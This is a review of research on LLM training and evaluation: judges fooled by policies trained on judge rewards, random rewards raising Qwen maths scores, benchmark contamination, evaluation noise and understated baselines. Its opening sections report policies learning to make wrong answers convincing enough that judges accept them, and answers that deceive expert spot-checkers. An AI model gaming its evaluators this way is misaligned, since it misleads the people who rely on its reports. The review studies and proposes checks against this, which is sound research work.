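In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics with its own verdicts as the reward, and made it answer without written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then had judges from other model families mark the same answers.

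| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Panel of three families, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the training seed with the smallest effect. Across three seeds, the panel accepted an average of 65.1% of wrong answers after training. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward did not solve the problem either.

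The Llama judge's false positives rose least here, but Llama judges are not generally safer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a small Qwen policy on similar problems against different judges, each set to accept 80% of correct answers at the start. After 100 to 150 steps, a 7B Qwen judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, an 8B Llama judge 76%, and a 7B OLMo judge 89%. Within each family, larger judges were harder to fool.

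Changing how the judge worked helped much more than changing its model family. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution while checking, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. After that change, only an answer that matched the judge's own mistake could fool it. This protection depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem, and it does not carry over directly to essays or advice, where there is no single answer to match.

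### Questions with known answers

Zhou and Wang could measure these failures because they had answer keys that the judges never saw. A team working on open-ended tasks can mix questions with known answers into its evaluators' ordinary work and record how many correct and wrong answers they accept. Rearranging the approval formula then gives an estimate of accuracy:

accuracy = (approval − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

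In the earlier example, this gives (67.5 − 65) / (70 − 65), or 50%, which is the true accuracy. But the denominator is only 5 points, so a 1-point error in the measured approval would change the estimate by 20 points. In Zhou's experiment, the corresponding difference for the training judge fell from 31 points to 6. When the difference is that small, known answers can be used to detect that the judge has failed, but not to correct its scores.

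The acceptance rates also have to come from the policy's current answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of verifier error on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The estimate also assumes that evaluators make the same errors on open-ended questions as on questions with known answers, which is hard to check.

Accuracy can stay flat because the judge is at fault, or because the training method might not work with any reward. Wang tested for the second possibility with a control run that rewarded correct answers. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points in the control, whereas judge rewards had produced no detectable gain. A policy with 0.5 billion parameters made no detectable gain even in the control, so its flat accuracy cannot be blamed on the judges.

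### More time and better tools for people

The programmers in the 2024 experiment used tools but still accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested longer fact-checking with unrestricted internet search and a structured form of AI assistance, and found no overall advantage.

Assistance can also mislead evaluators if it shows them a model's opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. When they saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the claims it had got wrong. Showing them only search results avoided this harm but did not help either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that one form of assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but did not raise it significantly where the model was wrong.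 Giving people smaller subtasks, without the model's answers, did not produce this imbalance.

Debate has had mixed results. In the 2025 fact-checking study, debate and search results were equally ineffective. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they followed a debate between models arguing for opposing answers, while weaker AI judges did not improve.

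When no answer is objectively correct, evaluators' own preferences may be unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped the preferences people had just expressed between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Giving evaluators more time would not necessarily make such preferences a better reference score.

### Spot checks by experts

Reading the answers exposed the policy that had fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. It also led Chandna and colleagues to the truncated passages, after they noticed that each of their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Both patterns were obvious, but Wen and colleagues warn that developers can miss subtler errors because they can be persuaded just as other evaluators can.

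The value of a spot check depends on how often the expert recognises a deceptive answer. If a fraction f of answers is deceptive and the expert recognises each one with probability r, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n answers is 1 − (1 − fr)ⁿ. With 5% deceptive answers and a sample of 60, the chance is 95% for an expert who recognises all of them, but only 26% for one who recognises a tenth. Finding no deceptive answers is therefore reassuring only if the team has measured r, for example by including answers already known to be deceptive.

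## Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Persuasive wording can't raise a model's score on mathematics problems when a program compares its final answers with an answer key. But the reward that researchers credit for a correctly measured gain may still have contributed little to it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with several rewards, keeping everything else the same. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory, where it scored 49.4% before training. The table gives the gains after 300 steps.

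| Reward | An answer earns 1 point if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A virtual coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts anything at all in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

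For the incorrect reward, Shao and colleagues kept only training problems on which the majority answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched that answer. An inverted reward would instead reward every wrong answer. They suggest that a response matching a likely mistake may still contain mostly sound steps, and it has to state a result that the program can parse.

When the experiment was repeated with eight more models, the two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse when the reward was random, given for incorrect answers or based on format.

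### What a gain without information means

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so when a coin toss decides the reward, correct and wrong answers both have an average normalised score of zero. Most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, but this does not explain why random rewards help, because most of the penalised answers are correct too.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any gain from training on random rewards must come from the starting model, the prompts or the training algorithm. If two teams run the same training with the same random draws but different answer keys, they end up with the same model, because no step of the training uses the key. The proof no longer applies if a team picks its best checkpoint by test accuracy, because that choice uses the answer key.

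A random-reward run is therefore a strict control for other papers that use the same model and benchmark. If a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 20 points, the gain alone is not evidence that the reward taught the model anything, because random rewards can raise the score as much. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods this way. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer on the test questions, and the other trains on a single example. Both consistently raised scores on Qwen models but often produced no gain on others. However, the researchers did little tuning for the other models. They also left out one component of the single-example method, and their version reached 54.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.2% for the original developers' checkpoint.

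The random-reward control shows that the size of the gain is poor evidence of better reasoning, but the correct reward may still have taught the model more than the 7.7-point difference between the two gains (29.1 with correct rewards, 21.4 with random ones) suggests. Two rewards can produce similar scores by changing the model in different ways. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing Python code first rose, then declined as the model got better at solving problems without it. With random rewards, the share rose to 95.6%.

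### Clipping bias, step by step

If the rewards contain no information, something else has to push the model in a useful direction. Shao and colleagues propose that the push comes from clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. The algorithm collects a batch of answers and then updates the policy several times on that batch. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answers. Clipping switches off some updates once ρ leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2:

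1. If an answer has a positive normalised score, the update raises the probability of its tokens, but only while ρ is below 1.2.
2. If the score is negative, the update lowers the probability, but only while ρ is above 0.8.
3. Between these limits, random positive and negative scores cancel out on average.
4. Above 1.2, only negative scores still have an effect, so the average push is downwards. Below 0.8, only positive scores have an effect, so the average push is upwards.

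Clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back whenever it has drifted too far. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping doesn't restrict its upward drift. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limit is only 0.024. Over many updates, the policy would concentrate on what it already tends to write.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code in its solutions, even though nothing runs it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) If training had only raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%, with both accuracies unchanged, the overall score would have risen by about 10 points. That is roughly half of the actual gain, so other things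 must have changed too.

Two interventions support a causal role for this habit. Making the untrained model begin each answer by announcing a Python solution raised its score by 15.0 points, but the same instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Shao and colleagues think the incorrect reward may have encouraged other useful habits, such as less repetition.

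The evidence that clipping caused the gain is weaker. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards produced no robust improvement in up to 650 steps. Two of their three methods changed the batch sizes so that clipping could never occur, which also cut the number of updates to one-eighth. The third removed clipping from the code, and the results varied widely between seeds, with some runs reaching high accuracy. Shao and colleagues presented clipping as a hypothesis in the June 2025 version of their paper and as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

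Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite with the same model and training data. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary random updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation is inconclusive because random updates partly cancel out, while a consistent push accumulates. A push one seventeenth as large as the random updates would match their cumulative effect after about 290 (17²) updates. The runs without clipping are better evidence against the explanation. Both teams found that clipping makes the policy more predictable, but Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve in runs where the policy became less predictable, so greater predictability isn't necessary for a gain.

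### Testing for memorised problems

A second explanation is that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Problems | Completed exactly by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed exactly by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
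| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It completed none of the problems from the last two benchmarks in the table, which appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. Together, these results are strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

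The gains in the original experiment fit this pattern. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, a single problem on either test is worth 3.3 points.

To exclude leaks entirely, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps each, and separately on 700 with ten steps, then tested it on 300 others of the same length. Because the answers are long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, the correct reward gave partial credit:

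reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the true one. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero.) If the true answer is 100 and the model gives 100.4, the reward is 0.798.

Only correct rewards produced steady gains, and the model trained on them eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems and none on ten-step problems. Inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

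Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. This is compatible with clipping bias, since the tokens of a memorised answer already have high probabilities. But the generated problems differ from MATH-500 in content as well as novelty. They test long decimal arithmetic, so habits that help with word problems may not help much. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling the original answers. When they retold problems with a different story, however, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorised solution methods that it associates with familiar wording.

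### Tracing memorised answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. During training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo.

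Yan and colleagues took the trained model and restored part of the original weights in layers 18 to 20. Accuracy on MATH-500 problems that they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%, but accuracy on LiveMathBench problems stayed at 70%. Their analysis suggests that these layers trigger recall of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it.

However, Yan and colleagues classed a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include any problem the model had really learned to solve. The untrained model scored 78% on the set used in this test, so some of its earlier failures may have been bad luck. They also treat MinervaMath as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed almost none of that benchmark's truncated problems.

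In a more selective test, a detector flagged prompts that seemed to trigger recall, and the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 only on those prompts. Of 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly solved, it got 19 wrong again, which links about 15% of the newly correct answers to this mechanism. The true share may be larger, because the neurons were still partly active. Accuracy on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench did not change because the detector flagged none of those problems.

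### Gains on problems without leaks

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because random rewards also helped models outside the Qwen-Math family. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned from a stronger model's answers. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. The model also improved with clipping. Contamination may still have contributed to these gains, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

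Chen and colleagues explain the gains by the model's existing accuracy. If n of G answers to a problem are correct, ideal rewards would give the correct answers a total score of n(G − n)/G, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. They show that random rewards reduce this total by n(G − n)/G on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are correct but only 1.75 if 14 are correct, so stronger models lose less. But the loss equals the whole ideal total, so the average remaining signal is zero at every level of accuracy. The formula for the variance explains why training is more stable in accurate models, but the theory doesn't explain why their accuracy rises.

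In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer clearer evidence of gains without leaks. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither model could complete truncated problems from KOR-Bench's Operation category.

| Model and task | Before training | Correct reward | Random reward | Format reward |
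|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen, Logic | 8.0% | 46.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama, Logic | 28.8% | 34.4% | 23.6% | 28.0% |

Random rewards raised both models' scores on Operation. Llama gained about as much from the format reward as from random rewards, so it may just have learned to present its answers properly. Qwen gained 26.4 points from random rewards but only 10.0 from the format reward, so better presentation doesn't fully explain its gain.

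*Mirage or Method?* attributes these differences to how well the model already fits the task, measured by pass@k. If a model can find the right answer in at least one of several attempts, almost any training may make it find that answer more reliably. Single-attempt accuracy is a worse guide. Qwen started lower on Operation than Llama did on Logic, yet Qwen improved and Llama got worse. The comparison covers only two models, so it cannot show how good the fit has to be.

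### Identical answers, identical rewards

Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the starting model from the effect of the answers it learns from. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. Each checkpoint wrote answers to generated arithmetic problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to these answers and then trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

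| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Highest final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. The quality of the sampled answers was the same for both learners, so something in the starting model must affect what random updates do to it. The gains can't come from recalling leaked test questions, because a program generated the problems. However, the extra training data may have made the later checkpoint more familiar with problems of this kind.

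Results varied widely between runs. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. In a separate experiment where the later checkpoint trained on its own fresh answers, four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the average gain was 26.8 points. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

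The gains also depended on the prompts. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised another OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can apparently improve at arithmetic just by repeatedly producing text in the form of a solution, even without a problem to solve.

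### What is agreed and what is disputed

The studies agree that the effect depends heavily on the starting model, and none disputes that MATH-500 problems leaked into Qwen2.5's training data. Correct rewards worked more reliably than random ones where researchers compared them, so the gains from random rewards don't show that accurate rewards are unnecessary.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raised scores. The results on Operation and on generated arithmetic show that a gain doesn't require leaked questions, but leaked questions could still explain much of the gain on MATH-500. Clipping may strengthen a model's existing habits, but the experiments without clipping gave conflicting results. Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that understated the model's ability. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's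 MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

Researchers also disagree about whether such gains count as improvement. *Spurious Rewards* says in its revised abstract that they "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", while Mao and colleagues see them as a way of measuring abilities that a model has but does not yet use. A user may not care whether a more reliable model learned something new, but someone evaluating a reward needs to know, because random rewards might have produced the same gain.

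### Using these controls in practice

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including spurious rewards as controls. Each control or test set rules out only some explanations.

| Design | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward | A gain that needs no information about correctness | Effects that appear in only some runs, and exploitation of the real verifier |
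| Format reward | A gain from presenting answers properly | Other habits, such as writing code |
| Second model family | Dependence on one family's pretraining | Leaks or habits that both families share |
| Problems newer than the model | Dependence on leaked questions | Similar older problems in the training data, and small effects if the set is short |
| Generated problems | Dependence on leaked questions, with as many problems as needed | Skills outside the generator's range, and familiarity with the type of problem |
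| Partial prompts | Memorised wording | Reworded leaks, and whether memory caused the gain |

A random-reward control should include several runs. If half of such runs produce a large gain, as in the experiment with eight OLMo-2 runs, a single run has a 50% chance of missing the effect, while the chance that five runs all miss it is about 3%. Experimenters should fix the number of steps in advance and train the control for as many steps as the main run, because random rewards often work more slowly.

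How often rewards are given also affects how fast scores rise. Shao and colleagues found gains of 15 to 20 points whether each answer had a 70% or a 0.1% chance of a reward. At 0.1%, with 64 problems per step and 16 answers each, only about one problem per step has any rewarded answer. A team could match the frequency of the real rewards more closely by shuffling them among the answers to each problem, which keeps the number of rewards per problem the same but removes their connection to correctness.

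Inverting the reward checks whether training responds to it at all. Performance should fall, as it did on the generated arithmetic. If it rises, the benchmark probably can't be used to compare rewards for that model.

A second model family needs its own run with correct rewards. If a new method and correct rewards both fail on Llama, the model or the training settings may be at fault. If correct rewards succeed, the new method's failure is stronger evidence against it. Openly documented models such as OLMo are also useful because researchers can search their training data for the test problems.

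Some problem endings are easy to guess, so partial-prompt tests need a comparison set newer than the model to show how many exact completions to expect from guessing alone. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of AIME 2025 problems exactly and Llama-3.1-8B completed 10.0%, although both models predate the test. Given the first 60%, neither completed any. Cutting the problems earlier therefore gives a clearer signal of memorization.

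## Reported reasoning gains tested again

In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before post-training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the same model at 64.3%. That difference of almost 15 points is as large as many published gains from reinforcement learning. To find out which gains were real, Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran published models on six mathematics tests with the same software and hardware.

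### How far scores move without training

They began by testing nine models, changing one evaluation setting at a time. Two of the settings, temperature and top-p, control how a model samples its answers. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens.

| What changed | Largest reported difference in score |
|---|---|
| Sampling seed | 15 points |
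| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

The paper describes the variation between seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. But on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points if the model samples its answers independently, so the larger figures are probably differences between the best and worst of the 20 runs.

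Some of the other differences may also be partly noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, averages of ten runs on five identical clusters would typically differ by about 4 points from lowest to highest, so the 8-point difference suggests a real hardware effect. The 4.5-point difference between two evaluation programs came from averages of only three runs and could be chance. The other model in that comparison scored 26.6% with both programs.

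Low token limits cut answers short and lowered scores. Instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual prompt template, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature and top-p for each model. Researchers should do this on separate problems, because tuning on the test problems will overstate the scores.

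### Standard errors on a small test

For a model with accuracy p on N problems, the standard error of one run is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 30 problems and 50% accuracy, it is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points.

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides this error into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from sampling answers at random, so repeating the test reveals it. Data noise comes from the choice of problems, since another 30 of the same kind might be easier or harder. Repeating the test on the same problems neither reveals nor reduces data noise.

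Suppose a base model solves ten problems with a probability of 90%, ten with 50% and ten with 10%. Its variance per problem is 0.25, of which 0.143 is prediction noise and 0.107 is data noise. Averaging ten runs cuts the prediction noise to 0.014 but leaves the data noise unchanged, so the standard error only falls from 9.1 to 6.4 points. Averaging more runs cannot bring it below about 6.0 points.

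Comparing two models on the same problems removes much of the remaining error. Suppose training raises the three probabilities to 90%, 70% and 20%, and accuracy therefore rises from 50% to 60%.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gain | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems, one run per model | 12.8 points | 0.8 |
| Same problems, one run per model | 10.1 points | 1.0 |
| Different problems, ten runs per model | 8.6 points | 1.2 |
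| Same problems, ten runs per model | 3.5 points | 2.9 |

A gain usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, and only the last comparison meets that threshold. Pairing reduces the standard error because a hard problem lowers both models' scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. Researchers get this benefit only if they subtract the scores problem by problem and calculate the standard error from those differences, rather than combining the two models' separate error bars.

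Wang found a similar pattern on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. In an unpaired comparison of single runs, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging runs reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

Many published comparisons lack this precision. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked whether leaderboards had enough questions for an 80% chance of detecting the differences they displayed at the usual 5% significance level. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons had too few. Evaluations can also understate their standard errors, for example by treating several paraphrases of one question as independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding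 by Messing that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40% to 60%.

For the Olmo 3 developers' repeated tests, mentioned earlier, Lambert lists these standard deviations, in points:

| Benchmark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | 1.24 |
| IFEval | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic, Omega | 0.56 each |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 samples | 0.54 |
| HumanEvalPlus | 0.46 |
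| AgiEval | 0.43 |
| BigBenchHard | 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench, average of 10 samples | 0.29 |
| MBPPPlus | 0.27 |
| MATH | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 0.22 |
| PopQA | 0.16 |

AIME scores look stable here only because the developers averaged 32 samples per problem. With one sample per problem, the score would have a standard deviation of about 3 points (0.54 × √32). These figures exclude data noise and variation between training runs.

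### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each AIME and AMC test ten times and the larger tests three times. Many of the models they checked started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. R1-Distill-1.5B itself scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also re-tested three models trained from it, with 32 samples per problem.

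| Model after reinforcement learning | Reported, AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues | *The Hidden Costs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

The two re-tests agree to within about 3 points, and both are well below the reported scores. Re-testing can also raise a score. In *The Hidden Costs*, one NVIDIA model scored 85.7% on AMC 2023, up from a reported 79.3%.

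Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust, significant gains for only one of the reinforcement-learning models built on R1-Distill-1.5B, DeepScaleR, which gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025. These gains have standard errors of 2.6 and 2.1 points from prediction noise, based on the paper's standard deviations. The case against another model, FastCuRL, is less clear. FastCuRL gained 7.6 and 4.7 points on the same two tests, each with a standard error of about 2.0, and scored higher than DeepScaleR on three of the other four tests.

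Reinforcement learning produced larger gains when it started from base models. The table also shows Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |
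| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |

Oat-Zero and LIMR improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Leaked problems could produce the same pattern. The choice of problems may also contribute, since each test has only 30. Open Reasoner Zero improved by about 16 points on both tests, so its gain is the most convincing of the three.

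Gains from supervised fine-tuning on larger models' reasoning also persisted on AIME 2025. OpenThinker scored 26.0%, up from 7.3% for the instruction-tuned model it started from. But these models learned from a stronger teacher, so the comparison doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is in itself the better training method.

### Baselines set too low

Inaccurate baselines can exaggerate a gain even if the trained model's score is right. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with the figure reported by its developers or in *A Sober Look*. Most of the papers had understated the baseline, and in several cases the trained model scored below the corrected baseline. Chandak and colleagues list ordinary causes,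 such as low token limits, unsuitable temperatures and programs that failed to recognise correct answers.

*Spurious Rewards* is one of the seven. If the base model really scores 64.3% on MATH-500 instead of 49.4%, the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 to 6.5. The format reward's gain of 13.8 points becomes a loss of 1.1.

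These corrected gains compare a trained model under one evaluation with a base model under another. If the better evaluation would also add 15 points to the trained model's score, the original gain was accurate. If training mainly taught the model to finish within the token limit and present its answer properly, the better evaluation would add much less. To tell which is true, someone must score both models under both evaluations. Chandak and colleagues call on researchers to release their trained models and individual answers. The audit also isn't fully independent of *A Sober Look*, because Prabhu worked on both.

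Some official baseline scores came from prompts that included worked examples, while the trained models were tested without them. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt that requires no training.

Another way to isolate the effect of formatting is to score the same answers twice. A strict score requires the requested format, and a lenient one accepts a correct answer in any form. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from a short training run to formatting. Over another 2,000 training steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting can't explain.

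### Variation between training runs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured how much scores varied between training seeds when they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and always picked the most probable token during testing, which removes sampling randomness. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between training recipes that they had been trying to explain.

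To detect a true difference Δ between two recipes with 90% probability at the 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

training runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ = 4.4, their largest effect of 6.3 points would need 11 runs per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points would need 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford either.

These run counts are very rough because they rely on an estimate of σ from only three runs. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ extends from 2.3 to 28 points, so detecting the larger effect could take anywhere from three runs to several hundred. The scores also look more like two typical runs and one failure than ordinary scatter. In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

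Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, found far less variation when they used reinforcement learning to train models to write code. They used three seeds for each of three rewards. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, six runs per reward would be enough to detect a 1-point difference.

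The two studies differ in model size, training method and test, so we can't tell from them which of these made training more stable. Behaviour can also be unstable when the overall score is stable. With one reward, the large models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, while the share of difficult problems they failed with incorrect code, rather than slow code, had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Researchers therefore have to estimate the standard deviation separately for each measure they report.

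Developers who want the best model can use this variation. Lambert recommends training several seeds of the most promising settings, because a lucky run produces a better model that they can keep. Researchers comparing methods, however, have to report all their runs.

### Pass@k and the reach of the base model

A gain in accuracy, even when measured precisely, can occur because training taught the model to solve new problems or because it made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, to distinguish between these explanations.

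Drawing only k answers per problem would give a noisy estimate. Instead, researchers draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one of ten answers is correct, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 50%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ gives 41% here and underestimates pass@k on average, while the estimator with C(n, k) is unbiased.

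In an invented test with two problems, the base model solves the easy one 50% of the time and the hard one 4%. After training, it solves the easy one 95% of the time and the hard one 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| 4 | 54.4% | 50.2% |
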